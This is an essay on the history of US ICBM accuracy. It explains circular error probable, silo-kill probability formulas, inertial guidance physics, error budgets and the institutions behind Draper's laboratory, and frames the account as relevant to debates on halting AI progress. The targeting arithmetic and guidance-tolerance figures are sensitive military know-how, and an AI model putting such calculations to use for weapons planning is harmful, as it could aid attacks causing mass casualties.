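# Intercontinental missile accuracy as a socially constructed trend, and what it suggests about halting AI progress

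## What is missile accuracy, and why did it matter?

A ballistic missile is a rocket whose engines burn for only the first few minutes of flight. The warhead then coasts through space and falls on its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can travel some 10,000 kilometres in about half an hour. The United States and the Soviet Union began deploying ICBMs with nuclear warheads at the end of the 1950s, and by 1964 the United States had more ICBMs than bombers on nuclear alert.

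The engineers who built the first American ICBMs expected a typical miss of one or two kilometres. By the late 1980s the figure was about 100 metres. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that particular laboratories, firms, armed services and strategic doctrines produced and sustained this improvement. He disputed the view, held by many observers, that it was simply the natural course of technology. If he was right, other trends that seem inevitable, including the growing capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, may depend on similar choices.

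### From launch to impact

Both superpowers kept their long-range missiles mainly on land and in submarines. Most land-based missiles stood in silos, which are underground concrete shafts with heavy doors. Submarines, which were very hard for an enemy to find, carried submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, *Scientific American*, 1983) divides an ICBM's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the main rocket fires for three to five minutes, and a smaller rocket then makes final adjustments to speed and direction. In free flight, the re-entry vehicles, which are heat-resistant cones that hold the warheads, fall through space without power or steering. In the re-entry phase, they enter the atmosphere at about 7,000 metres per second and explode over their targets.

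A missile does all its steering in the first several minutes, and a small error in velocity when it releases the warhead grows over thousands of kilometres with nothing to correct it. Winds, variations in air density and uneven burning of the nose cone add further errors during re-entry. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are harder to make accurate because their guidance also depends on knowing exactly where the boat is and how fast it is moving. This was one reason why analysts in 1983 still thought SLBMs too inaccurate to use against silos.

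In the late 1960s the United States began to test missiles that carried several warheads, each of which could strike a separate target. Engineers call these warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A small final rocket releases them one after another, changing course slightly between releases. MIRVs changed what an accurate missile could do.

### Circular error probable

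Missile accuracy is usually measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads are expected to land. The other half are expected to land outside it, some of them well outside. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile.

Bunn and Tsipis instead centre the circle on the average point of impact. Their CEP therefore leaves out "bias", their term for an offset shared by a whole batch of warheads, as when they all land south of the target because the map has it in the wrong place. Nobody has fired a volley of ICBMs along a wartime route to measure their accuracy, so every published CEP is an estimate based on a limited number of test flights and a good deal of modelling. Experts have disputed many of these estimates.

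### Silos and cities

Whether a given CEP is good enough depends on the target. Military planners call a target "hard" if it was built to withstand blast, like a missile silo or buried command post, and "soft" otherwise. They express hardness as the overpressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), that would destroy the target. In the 1970s the US Air Force was rebuilding the silos of its Minuteman missiles, the mainstay of its ICBM force, to raise their hardness from about 300 psi to about 2,000.

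Counterforce targeting means aiming at the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons, and countercity targeting means aiming at cities in retaliation. (Strategists also use the term "countervalue" for a slightly wider class of targets that includes industry and power stations.) Cities are soft targets, but so are airfields, naval bases and radars. As Leitenberg (1985) points out in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, counterforce does not always mean hard targets, but in practice the argument about it has been almost entirely about silos.

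A short formula connects CEP with the chance of destroying a target. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the form that analysts commonly use. Suppose that the misses scatter around the aim point in a two-dimensional bell curve, equally wide in every direction, with standard deviation σ. The chance that a warhead lands within a distance R is then 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²). Half the warheads fall within 1.1774σ, which is by definition the CEP. Rewriting the expression in terms of CEP gives:

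P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Here R is the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the target, and P is the probability that one warhead does so. The formula holds only under generous assumptions: every warhead arrives and explodes (perfect reliability), there is no bias, the target is always destroyed within R and always survives beyond it, and the scatter is circular. Circular scatter is at best an approximation when missiles stray further along their line of flight than across it.

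As an illustration, R can be set at 300 metres for a silo and 5 kilometres for a city. According to Bunn and Tsipis, the first is close to the real figure for a half-megaton warhead against a 2,000-psi silo. The second is roughly the distance at which, by their account, a 550-kiloton explosion produces an overpressure of 5 psi, enough to bring down most houses.

| CEP | Chance of destroying the silo (R = 300 m) | Chance of devastating the aim point in the city (R = 5 km) |
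|---|---|---|
| 2,300 m | 1% | 96% |
| 1,000 m | 6% | over 99.99% |
| 300 m | 50% | over 99.99% |
| 150 m | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 100 m | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Reducing CEP from a kilometre to 100 metres takes a warhead from almost certain to fail against the silo to almost certain to destroy it, but makes no noticeable difference against the city. Even the top row overstates how much inaccuracy matters against a city, because a city spreads over many kilometres and a warhead that misses the centre by two or three kilometres still hits a populated area.

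A bigger bomb is a poor substitute for accuracy, because the distance at which an explosion produces a given overpressure grows only with the cube root of its yield, the energy it releases. Since the formula contains the square of this distance, R, the exponent is proportional to yield^(2/3)/CEP², a quantity that analysts call lethality. Halving the CEP multiplies lethality by four. To get the same gain from yield alone, the attacker needs 4^(3/2), or eight, times the yield. (Leitenberg mistakenly writes that lethality itself rises eightfold.) To match a tenfold cut in CEP, a half-megaton warhead would need a thousand times the yield, or 500 megatons.

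The defender can respond by hardening its silos. By Leitenberg's figures, an attacker needs a lethality of 39 for a 95 per cent chance of destroying a 300-psi silo, and 150 for one of 2,000 psi. That is nearly a fourfold increase, so the Air Force's rebuilding programme offset about one halving of Soviet CEP. Even a 10,000-psi silo requires a lethality of only 453, another factor of three. Hardening could delay the effect of a steady fall in CEP, but each further gain was harder to achieve.

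### The fear of a first strike

A silo protects a missile so that its owner can still retaliate after an attack. If the other side can reliably destroy silos, the owner has a reason to fire before losing the missiles, and the other side knows it. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a once-secret RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, describes this as crisis instability, in which two forces that threaten each other's survival give both owners an incentive to shoot first.

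MIRVs made the incentive stronger. When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker who used two missiles on every silo would run out before the victim did. A missile with ten accurate warheads could threaten five silos at two warheads each, and if the missiles in those silos also carried several warheads, the attacker could destroy many more warheads than it used.

In the autumn of 1977 the Soviet Union began to test a much more accurate guidance system for its MIRVed missiles. Bunn and Tsipis work through the calculation that alarmed Washington. With an estimated CEP of 250 metres and a yield of about 550 kilotons, one Soviet warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, as the formula also gives for an R of 300 metres. Two warheads had an 86 per cent chance, so by this calculation 2,000 warheads would destroy about 860 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American strategists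 called the danger the "window of vulnerability", and it became the main justification for two new, more accurate American missiles, the land-based MX (later renamed Peacekeeper) and the submarine-launched Trident II.

Bunn and Tsipis thought the danger was exaggerated. If only 75 per cent of the warheads worked, the expected share of silos destroyed fell from 86 to 72 per cent. It fell to 45 per cent if accuracy, yield, reliability and silo hardness all turned out somewhat worse than a Soviet planner hoped, and the first explosions damaged the warheads that followed. A leader considering an attack would have to weigh the bad outcomes as well as the average one. President Reagan's administration proposed to answer the threat by putting 100 MX missiles, with ten warheads each, into existing Minuteman silos. Bunn and Tsipis's calculations suggested that the MX missiles would be better targets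 than the missiles they replaced. If the Soviet Union fitted its accurate guidance to its largest warheads, 200 of them could destroy about 770 American warheads, even under the assumptions unfavourable to the Soviet attack.

The dispute over these calculations reflected a disagreement about how leaders would respond to an attack. Leitenberg attributes the alarmed view to Paul Nitze, a veteran American defence official. In this view, a Soviet strike could destroy most American ICBMs while using a small part of the Soviet force. An American president would then hesitate to retaliate, for fear that the Soviets would fire their remaining missiles at American cities, and this prospect alone would let Moscow blackmail the United States in a crisis. Critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin and the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy replied that the strike would probably fail, and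 that no Soviet leader could count on American restraint even if it succeeded. They thought an assured ability to destroy the attacker's society was enough to deter an attack.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument on this point. The submarines at sea and any bombers already in the air would have survived even a perfect attack on the silos, and a smaller CEP would not have made it easier to predict whether a president would hold back from retaliating. In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, which Reagan had appointed to advise on the MX, accepted that one part of the force could be vulnerable so long as the others were not. The fear could still shape what both countries built, even if it was not well founded.

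### Thirty years of falling CEP

Published estimates of CEP come from different years and different kinds of source, and they do not always agree. The oldest source used here, *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* (1960), is an engineering report on the first American ICBM. It gives separate figures for a version steered by radio commands from the ground and one with inertial guidance, which uses on-board instruments to measure the missile's accelerations. Both figures are optimistic because they leave out re-entry and other errors that would add about half a nautical mile of scatter. Combining the errors in the usual way (the square root of the sum of the squares) would put the radio-guided Atlas at roughly 1,200 metres and the inertial one at about 2,500. A more recent source, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference table *Design Characteristics of United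 States Missiles* (2012), covers the missiles still in service.

| Missile | In service from | Estimated CEP | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1959 | 800 m (radio) or 2,300 m (inertial), guidance errors only | *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* |
| Minuteman I | 1962 | 1,100–2,000 m | Builder and colleagues (1,500 m); later reference works for the range |
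| Titan II | 1963 | 1,300 m | Builder and colleagues |
| Minuteman II | 1965 | 850 m at first, 670 m by 1975; some later sources about 450 m | Builder and colleagues; later reference works |
| Minuteman III | 1970 | 300–430 m in 1975; 185 m in 1983; 100–200 m in 2013 | Builder and colleagues; Bunn and Tsipis; NTI |
| MX (Peacekeeper) | 1986 | 40–90 m | Later reference works |
| Trident II | 1990 | Close to that of MX | MacKenzie |

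Estimates for individual missiles differ widely. The RAND study gives Minuteman III's CEP as 1,000 feet in one place and 1,400 in another. But CEP falls over time on any reading of the table. The trend also continued within a single type of missile. In 1975 the Air Force was already paying for work on Minuteman III's guidance software that it expected to reduce the CEP to between 180 and 240 metres.

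The purpose of the later part of the fall is harder to explain. Builder and colleagues judged in 1975 that American ICBMs were already "more than adequate" in accuracy for the "modest" technical demands of attacking cities and industry. By the rough arithmetic above, the inertial Atlas had met those demands in 1960. MacKenzie likewise starts from the observation that extreme accuracy is unnecessary for threatening to destroy the enemy's society but essential for counterforce.

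Leitenberg concluded from documents declassified in the early 1980s that American war plans had aimed chiefly at Soviet forces since the early 1950s, rather than relying on the threat to cities alone. Better accuracy therefore had a military use all along, but this does not settle why accuracy kept improving. Many of the forces in those plans were soft targets, and fifteen years after Atlas the RAND study still rated the ability of American ICBMs to destroy silos as modest, since one reliable missile would not, on average, destroy one Soviet silo. The US Navy was content for years with missiles that could destroy only soft targets. The RAND study also found little historical support for the idea that strategic logic set the size of the missile forces, and gave more weight to political, institutional and economic factors. Accuracy presents a similar puzzle, because CEP fell with one missile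 after another for thirty years, although the first of them could already do what deterrence by a threat to cities required.

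## How does inertial guidance work, and how was it made believable?

Inertial guidance uses only instruments inside the missile, so nobody can jam it and it needs no help from the ground after launch. Most of the fall in CEP between Atlas and Trident II came from better instruments of this kind and better knowledge of what those instruments cannot measure. In the late 1940s, some eminent physicists thought inertial guidance could not work at all.

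### From acceleration to a point on the map

The basic instrument is the accelerometer, which in its simplest form is a small mass held between two springs in a case. When the case accelerates, the mass lags behind and compresses one spring, and the amount of compression gives the acceleration. Three accelerometers set at right angles can measure acceleration in any direction.

An accelerometer does not register gravity. On the launch pad, the ground pushes the case upwards and the instrument shows an upward acceleration of one g (9.8 metres per second per second), although the missile is standing still. In free fall, gravity accelerates the case and the mass inside it equally, so the reading is zero although the missile is falling ever faster. Stratton points out in *The Schuler Pendulum and Inertial Navigation* that no measurement can distinguish a gravitational force from an inertial one.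 An accelerometer therefore measures only the push of the engine, the air or the ground, which engineers call specific force.

The readings are useless unless we also know which way the accelerometers point. Gyroscopes, fast-spinning wheels whose axles keep their direction in space unless something twists them, provide this information. Engineers mount three gyroscopes and three accelerometers on a small "stable platform" inside a set of pivoted rings, or gimbals. When the missile tips over from the vertical, the gyroscopes detect the turn and motors drive the gimbals the other way, so the platform keeps its orientation.

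Friction or a slight imbalance slowly twists a gyroscope's axle, and the platform drifts with it, leaving the accelerometers pointing in slightly wrong directions. Hattis (2019), in *How Doc Draper Became the Father of Inertial Guidance*, describes how the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reduced this drift under its founder, Charles Stark Draper. The laboratory put a dense fluid in the narrow gap between the gyroscope's cylinder and its container, so that the cylinder floated and its bearings carried very little weight. Heaters kept the fluid at a steady temperature because its viscosity affected the readings.

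The remaining steps are arithmetic. If f is the specific force and g(r) is the acceleration of gravity at position r, then:

- acceleration: a = f + g(r)
- velocity: v = v₀ + ∫ a dt
- position: r = r₀ + ∫ v dt

The computer adds gravity to the measured force, sums the accelerations over time to get velocity, and sums the velocities to get position. It gets the value of gravity from a stored model of the Earth, using the position it has just calculated. On the launch pad, the upward reading of one g cancels the downward pull of gravity, so the calculated acceleration is correctly zero. The starting velocity v₀ and position r₀ have to come from outside the system.

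The guidance system steers the missile by bringing it to the right velocity and then shutting off the engine. At each moment of the boost phase, a certain velocity would let the warhead coast to its target. The difference between that velocity and the actual one is the "velocity to be gained", and the engine must reduce it to zero.

Engineers at first found this hard to calculate on board. FORCE's *How one man's vision and determination led to unexpected breakthrough*, an extract from Thomas Wildenberg's history of Draper's laboratory, tells how the mathematicians Richard Battin and Hal Laning took up the problem for Atlas. Their first method, Delta Guidance, stored a planned trajectory in the missile and steered it back whenever it strayed. This needed a great deal of stored data and a complete navigation system, which was a heavy load for the analogue computers of 1955. They later found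 a shorter way, called Q-guidance. If V is the velocity to be gained and f the accelerometer reading, then:

dV/dt = −f − QV

Q is a table of nine numbers that describes how the required velocity changes with position. Gravity drops out of the equation because it changes the missile's actual velocity and the required coasting velocity by the same amount. Q contains gravity's effects, and engineers could calculate it before launch on a large computer on the ground.

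### How small an error is allowed

The standard equation for a coasting body shows how much depends on the velocity at cut-off. It ignores the atmosphere and the Earth's rotation and puts the cut-off point at the Earth's surface:

tan(Φ/2) = λ sin γ cos γ / (1 − λ cos² γ), where λ = v²/gR

Φ is the range expressed as an angle at the Earth's centre, R is the Earth's radius, v is the speed at cut-off and γ is the angle of climb. For a range of 10,000 kilometres, the path that needs the least energy has a cut-off speed of about 7,200 metres per second and a climb of 22.5 degrees. An extra metre per second at cut-off moves the point of impact about 6 kilometres further. This agrees with the engineers' rule of thumb for ICBMs of roughly one nautical mile of miss for every foot per second of error in speed.

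To land within 100 metres of its target, a missile can therefore have a speed error of only 1.7 centimetres per second, or about two parts in a million. A missile accelerating at five g gains that much speed in a third of a millisecond. No large rocket engine can be shut off that precisely, which is why the small final rocket is needed.

Errors in other directions matter less, so the scatter of impacts is not truly circular. A sideways velocity error of one metre per second moves the impact by about one kilometre, and on the least-energy path a tiny error in the angle of climb has almost no effect on range.

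Accuracy depends on launch conditions as well as guidance instruments. An error in the launch position shifts the point of impact, and for a submarine the boat's speed matters even more than its position. An unnoticed error of one knot would carry over into the cut-off velocity and cause a miss of about 3 kilometres at intercontinental range. The platform also has to face the right way at launch. Bollay (1966), in *A Critical Meeting on the Development of Inertial Navigation*, calculates that an error of a hundredth of a degree in the initial heading puts a missile about 3,500 feet, or just over a kilometre, to one side after 5,060 miles.

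Gravity is another quantity that the guidance system must be given from outside. Mountains and dense rock change the strength and direction of the Earth's pull. The accelerometers cannot detect these changes, so a gap in the gravity map causes an error in the calculated velocity. An unmapped pull of thirty millionths of a g along the line of flight throughout a three-minute boost would cause a miss of about 320 metres. This is an upper limit, because such irregularities weaken with height. Re-entry then adds further scatter after steering has ended.

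An error budget lists these separate sources of miss distance and the size of each one's contribution. If the errors are independent, some of them will partly cancel others, so the total is smaller than their plain sum. Statisticians add the squares and take the square root:

total = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …)

The table below gives a simplified error budget for a range of 10,000 kilometres. The middle column uses the gyroscope and accelerometer quality that Bollay's colleagues discussed in 1949, and the half nautical mile of scatter that the Atlas engineers allowed for re-entry and other effects. The right-hand column shows one combination of improvements that would reduce the total to about 100 metres.

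| Source of error | Miss with 1949-quality instruments | Miss in a 100-metre system |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 1,070 m (error of 100 millionths of a g) | 53 m (5 millionths) |
| Initial heading | 1,110 m (0.01 degree) | 56 m (0.0005 degree) |
| Gyroscope drift during boost | 30 m (0.01 degree an hour) | 30 m (unchanged) |
| Gravity map | 320 m (30 millionths of a g) | 32 m (3 millionths) |
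| Re-entry | 930 m | 50 m |
| **Total (root of the sum of squares)** | **1,830 m** | **102 m** |

The first total is close to the one or two kilometres that the builders of the early ICBMs expected. A perfect gravity map would reduce it by only about 30 metres, while halving the heading error would reduce it by about 270. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that lags and holds back the rest, and engineers can use an error budget to find theirs.

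A missile accurate to 100 metres required progress from surveyors, gravity mappers and nose-cone designers as well as gyroscope makers. Even with perfect instruments, the total error would have stayed above 900 metres without improvements in re-entry.

### The problem of the vertical

In 1873 Joseph John Murphy suggested the idea of navigating from inside a closed box, in a discussion in the journal *Nature* of how animals find their way home. He pictured a ball hanging from the roof of a railway carriage. Each change in the carriage's motion would jolt the ball, and a machine that recorded the size, direction and time of every jolt could in principle work out where the carriage had gone. Between the world wars the inventor Johann Boykow pursued the idea in Germany, where engineers later built a simple form of inertial guidance for the V-2 rocket.

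Murphy's sketch leaves out a difficulty for vehicles that travel over the Earth's surface. To measure horizontal movement, the accelerometers must be level. If the platform tilts by even a hundredth of a degree, they pick up a small part of the upward force that supports the vehicle against gravity, and the computer counts it as forward acceleration. A plumb line can't reliably show what is level, because it swings backwards whenever the vehicle speeds up.

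The German engineer Max Schuler had published a solution in 1923. A pendulum whose string was as long as the Earth's radius would have its bob at the Earth's centre, so it would point straight down however its upper end moved over the surface. Such a pendulum has a period of 2π√(R/g), or 84.4 minutes. Nobody can build one with a string that long, but an instrument with the same period would behave the same way. Schuler was among those who doubted that this would lead to a practical navigator. According to the exchange of views in which Stratton took part, the best apparatus in Schuler's 1923 paper reached a period of about thirty minutes.

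In the years after the Second World War, the physicist George Gamow raised an objection in principle to inertial guidance in a paper called "Vertical, Vertical, Who's Got the Vertical?", according to Zimmerman's (1992) review of *Inventing Accuracy* in *Physics Today*. Einstein's equivalence principle holds that no experiment inside a closed box can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Gamow argued that a device in such a box therefore cannot find the true vertical, so it cannot determine whether its accelerometers are level. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett raised a similar objection.

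Gamow was right about the physics, but his conclusion does not follow, because the navigator does not have to detect gravity. The designers already know how gravity behaves around the Earth and can build that knowledge into the box, along with the starting point. If the vehicle has travelled a distance x, the vertical has turned through an angle x/R, where R is the Earth's radius, and a motor can turn the platform by that amount.

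This arrangement also limits the growth of errors, as Bollay explains. Suppose that an accelerometer reads too high by a small amount Δa. The computer overestimates the distance x and turns the platform too far. The tilted accelerometer now picks up a component of gravity that opposes the original error, so the error in position obeys

d²x/dt² = Δa − (g/R)x

which has the solution

x = (Δa/g) R (1 − cos 2πt/T), with T = 84.4 minutes.

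On a round Earth, the horizontal error from a tilted platform swings back and forth without growing. For a tilt of a hundredth of a degree, it never exceeds 7,300 feet, whereas the formula for a flat Earth, ½Δa t², gives an error of more than 50 miles after a flight of two hours and forty-nine minutes. Errors in height do grow, because the same kind of feedback amplifies them, and drift in the gyroscopes still adds to the error in proportion to time.

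The 84-minute effect matters much less for ballistic missiles, since their instruments guide them for only a few minutes. Gamow's objection is also easier to answer for missiles, because their platforms hold a fixed direction in space and their designers calculate the pull of gravity in advance. The dispute still mattered for missiles because it was about whether officials should pay for inertial instruments of any kind.

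### From a possible device to an accurate one

The theory was sound, but gyroscopes were not yet accurate enough. A drift of one degree an hour shifts the calculated position by about 60 nautical miles every hour. In 1947 Draper estimated that gyroscopes would have to improve a hundredfold to a thousandfold. According to Bollay, the best wartime aircraft gyroscopes had drifted by about 12 degrees an hour, and the V-2's by about a tenth of that. By 1949 Bollay's company, North American Aviation, was measuring drift of about 0.01 degrees an hour in the laboratory, about a thousand times better than the aircraft gyroscopes and a hundred times better than the V-2's.

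Bollay, the technical director of the company's missile laboratory, describes how his team presented this result to Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force. Symington was puzzled because a few days earlier a distinguished scientist, whom Bollay calls "Dr. X", had told him that a missile with a range of 2,000 miles might land within 150 miles of its target, and that the Air Force should stick to manned aircraft. The engineers were promising errors less than a hundredth as large. Symington asked them to repeat the briefing in front of Dr. X.

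Dr. X objected that errors grow with the square or cube of the flight time, so a small miss at 200 miles would become an enormous one at 2,000. The company's head of guidance, a former student of his, replied by citing the 84-minute effect. Dr. X left saying that he had much to think about and that flight tests would have to settle the question. In 1966 Symington wrote to Bollay that the second briefing had changed Dr. X's thinking and "guaranteed the future of the guided missile".

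Both men had been on the winning side and were recalling the event seventeen years later, so that judgement should be discounted somewhat. The Air Force's next step was more cautious than Symington's letter suggests. The Air Force asked the company for a longer-range weapon, which became the Navaho, a winged missile that cruised through the atmosphere. Bollay says the Air Force wanted accuracy at least ten times better than the best gyroscopes and accelerometers had then shown. A cruising missile could carry star trackers to make up the difference.

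The demand for accuracy then fell. In the early 1950s the United States developed thermonuclear warheads, which were so powerful that a ballistic missile could miss by miles and still destroy a city. According to FORCE, the committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann that outlined Atlas asked for a CEP of five miles or better. Draper told them he could foresee much better accuracy. Inertial guidance thus won its place in ICBMs when the requirement was unusually easy to meet, and the instruments had years to improve before anyone needed them to hit a silo.

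### Draper and his sponsors

Draper's laboratory needed money long before it could prove that its devices would work. To explain how it got the money, *Inventing Accuracy* borrows the sociologist John Law's term "heterogeneous engineering", which means building a technology by arranging people, money and institutions as well as hardware. Law developed the idea in *Technology and Heterogeneous Engineering* from the Portuguese voyages of the fifteenth century. To get past Cape Bojador on the African coast and home again, the Portuguese needed sturdier ships, the magnetic compass and a new route that swung far out into the Atlantic to pick up favourable winds. Each was useful only in combination with the others, and any could fail.

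Draper began assembling such a combination before anyone asked him to work on missiles. In 1940 he and his students at MIT designed a gyroscopic gunsight for anti-aircraft guns, but at first neither the government nor industry wanted it. Hattis describes how naval officers studying under Draper persuaded the US Navy to test it. Industry eventually made about 100,000 of the gunsights, and Draper came out of the war with a reputation and former students throughout the armed services.

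One of these was Leighton Davis of the Air Force's armament laboratory. In 1944 he and Draper began to discuss a self-contained navigation system, and in 1945 Draper's laboratory won a contract for a bombing system that would err by no more than two miles after ten hours of flight. The first version, called FEBE, weighed 4,000 pounds and flew in 1949. Hattis takes the flights to show that inertial navigation was feasible over moderate distances. That is a generous reading, since FEBE also used sightings of a star. Hattis works at the successor to Draper's laboratory and writes from its point of view.

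Gamow's objection, which rested on the equivalence principle, could have ended the funding. Draper organised a classified conference on the subject and invited Gamow and all the groups the Air Force was paying to work on it. When Gamow did not come, the sponsors took his absence as an admission that he was wrong, and they kept funding the work. His absence did not resolve the objection, which Schuler had answered a quarter of a century before. But few of the officials who controlled the budget could have judged the physics for themselves, and they had now seen a roomful of specialists who believed in the project.

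Demonstrations built credibility more openly. Draper's next system, SPIRE, navigated without the stars and weighed 3,000 pounds. On 7 February 1953, after a one-hour trial the day before, it guided a B-29 bomber on autopilot from Bedford, Massachusetts, to Los Angeles. The team wrote up the results that night and presented them the next day at a symposium called to discuss whether purely inertial flight was possible. One flight is very weak evidence about average accuracy, but it was enough to settle that question. Draper also handed out wallet-sized graphs of his instruments' performance, known as "Doc's dollar bills", which *Inventing Accuracy* treats as tools for building credibility.

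The laboratory probably gained more from training military officers than from any of this. Benjamin Blasingame, an Air Force officer, took a doctorate at MIT in 1950 with a dissertation on automatic airborne navigation. By 1954 this former student of the laboratory was the guidance expert on the staff of General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ICBM programme. Schriever's organisation took over the funding of Draper's missile studies in 1955. According to FORCE, Blasingame undoubtedly influenced that decision.

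Law warns against explanations that would credit a success like this to salesmanship. He thinks social factors should get no special priority, because winds and currents may be harder to change than any patron. The same applies to bearing friction. If the gyroscopes had kept drifting by a degree an hour, SPIRE would have missed Los Angeles by hundreds of miles, and wallet cards would not have helped. Patronage explains why anyone kept paying for eight years while the gyroscopes were still too poor. *Inventing Accuracy* goes further and argues that the military "need" for closed-box navigation was itself partly a product of this work, since a need for the device was about as meaningful as a need for anti-gravity until engineers made it credible.

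Draper also had rivals. North American Aviation's guidance group became a separate division, Autonetics, and its system was used to navigate submarines after the Navaho was cancelled. Northrop, another aircraft company, combined inertial instruments with star trackers for its long-range cruise missile. At Huntsville, Alabama, the German engineers who had built the V-2 were designing missiles for the US Army. They preferred gyroscopes supported by a film of gas to Draper's, which floated in fluid. Their colleague Fritz Mueller had devised an accelerometer for the V-2 in which an off-balance gyroscope turned at a rate proportional to the acceleration, so the total angle of turn gave the velocity directly. Draper's SPIRE used instruments of the same type.

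Because these groups existed, inertial guidance probably would not have disappeared without Draper. But they all depended on military contracts, so we cannot conclude that it would have developed without the armed services.

### Why radio guidance lost

Radio guidance was still a serious competitor to inertial guidance. In a radio system, ground stations near the launch site track the rising missile, a large computer compares its path with the required path, and a transmitter sends commands to steer and to cut off the engine. The heavy, delicate equipment stays on the ground, where engineers can maintain it, and the missile needs only a receiver and a simple autopilot.

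In the 1950s radio guidance was also more accurate than inertial guidance. Including the scatter from re-entry, the inertial Atlas had only about a quarter of the radio version's lethality against a hard target. If the Air Force had cared only about accuracy, it would have kept radio.

It gave up radio guidance because of radio's weaknesses in war, according to *Inventing Accuracy*. Antennas have to stand in the open, so an enemy could destroy them even if every missile was safe in its silo, and might also jam the signals. A ground station could guide only a few missiles at a time, which was awkward for a force that might have to launch hundreds within minutes. These were sound military reasons, but they mattered most to a force that expected to fire after an attack. A country that planned to strike first would have had less reason to worry about its antennas.

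Inertial guidance also had better-placed supporters. *Inventing Accuracy* describes an informal network of Air Force officers and engineers, the "guidance mafia", who were committed to inertial guidance and to making it more accurate. Draper's original contract for Atlas covered only a study of a system that might replace Azusa, the ground-based tracking system. By 1955 the work had advanced far enough for the Air Force to apply it to Thor, an intermediate-range missile. Draper's laboratory designed the guidance system, and AC Spark Plug, a division of General Motors, developed it for production. This arrangement became the model for the laboratory's later missile work. Thor flew under full inertial control in December 1957.

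The Navy's Polaris missile needed inertial guidance from the start, because a submarine hiding in the ocean could not bring a ground station with it. Draper's laboratory designed that system too. According to Hattis, it weighed 225 pounds, compared with 3,000 for SPIRE seven years earlier, and had a CEP of about two nautical miles. Polaris's later successors would correct their course by sighting a star. The Air Force used inertial guidance in the later versions of Atlas and in every Minuteman.

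The switch from radio to inertial guidance changed who could improve accuracy. Much of the precision of radio guidance depended on radars and computers on the ground, which many electronics companies knew how to build. Inertial guidance depended on gyroscopes and accelerometers that only a few laboratories and firms could make, and those organisations had strong reasons to keep improving them.

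## Why did the Air Force pursue accuracy while the Navy held back?

In the early 1960s Draper's laboratory designed guidance systems for both services. Titan II, an Air Force ICBM, had a CEP of about 1.2 kilometres. Polaris, the Navy's first submarine missile, had a CEP of about two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres). Part of the gap arose because a moving submarine's position is known less precisely than a silo's. The rest arose because the two services wanted different things. The Air Force kept paying for better instruments, while the Navy office that built the submarine missiles showed little interest in them for about fifteen years, even when its own contractors offered them.

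MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi traced the Navy's guidance decisions in two 1988 papers. Spinardi's *From Polaris to Trident* (1994) covers the whole history, drawing on interviews with many of the people involved. Comparing the two services helps test MacKenzie's argument because they belonged to the same country, faced the same enemy and could hire the same laboratories.

### The Air Force's targets

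The Air Force's interest in accuracy began with its bombers. Its commanders expected Soviet aircraft to deliver atomic bombs early in any war and planned to destroy those aircraft on the ground. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made "blunting" the Soviet atomic force one of three main tasks for American bombers, alongside attacks on Soviet industry and on advancing Soviet troops. The war plans that Leitenberg describes, which aimed chiefly at military forces, grew out of this mission. When the Soviet Union began putting missiles into silos in the 1960s, blunting came to mean destroying silos, so existing doctrine already gave Air Force officers a reason to want a smaller CEP.

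The first accuracy requirement for Atlas was strict, at 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) according to *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), the Draper laboratory's official history. Von Neumann's committee recommended relaxing it, to two or three nautical miles by this account and five miles by FORCE's, but Charles Stark Draper insisted that he could beat even the original figure. No American ICBM did so until Minuteman II or Minuteman III, depending on the estimate.

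The officers of the "guidance mafia" kept this ambition alive despite the easier requirement. When the Air Force ordered Thor, it wanted a CEP of one nautical mile within two years, and some of those involved doubted that an inertial system could be ready. According to the Draper history, Draper settled the matter by persuading his former student Benjamin Blasingame in an evening conversation, and radio guidance became the backup. The laboratory may have exaggerated its founder's role, but the decision does seem to have rested on Blasingame's trust in his former teacher.

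Polaris gave the Air Force another reason to care about accuracy. If nuclear missiles were only meant to threaten cities, a submarine could do the job and was harder to find than a silo. The Air Force needed a task for the ICBM that a submarine could not perform, and destroying Soviet forces was the obvious one. In 1960 Air Force leaders took up the work of William Kaufmann, a RAND analyst who argued that the United States should spare Soviet cities at the start of a war and attack military targets instead. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, announced a version of this "no cities" policy in June 1962. He soon retreated from it in public, partly because the Air Force used it to ask for more missiles. He began to judge the size of the force by its ability to destroy Soviet society, but the military targets stayed in the war plans.

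### From Minuteman to MX

Autonetics won the contract for Minuteman's guidance system and supplied a new version for each model. Minuteman I had to be ready to launch about a minute after an order, too soon for gyroscopes to spin up and settle. Autonetics supported the spinning wheels on a film of gas so they could run continuously for years without wearing out. For Minuteman II, it built the computer from integrated circuits, which were then new and gave it more capacity for steering calculations and a choice of stored targets.

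The guidance set for Minuteman III included the pendulous integrating gyro accelerometer, or PIGA, a descendant of Fritz Mueller's V-2 instrument. PIGAs were difficult to make but were among the most precise accelerometers available. Estimated CEP roughly halved between Minuteman II and Minuteman III. Each of these guidance sets came as part of a new missile, so nobody outside the Air Force had to decide separately in favour of greater accuracy.

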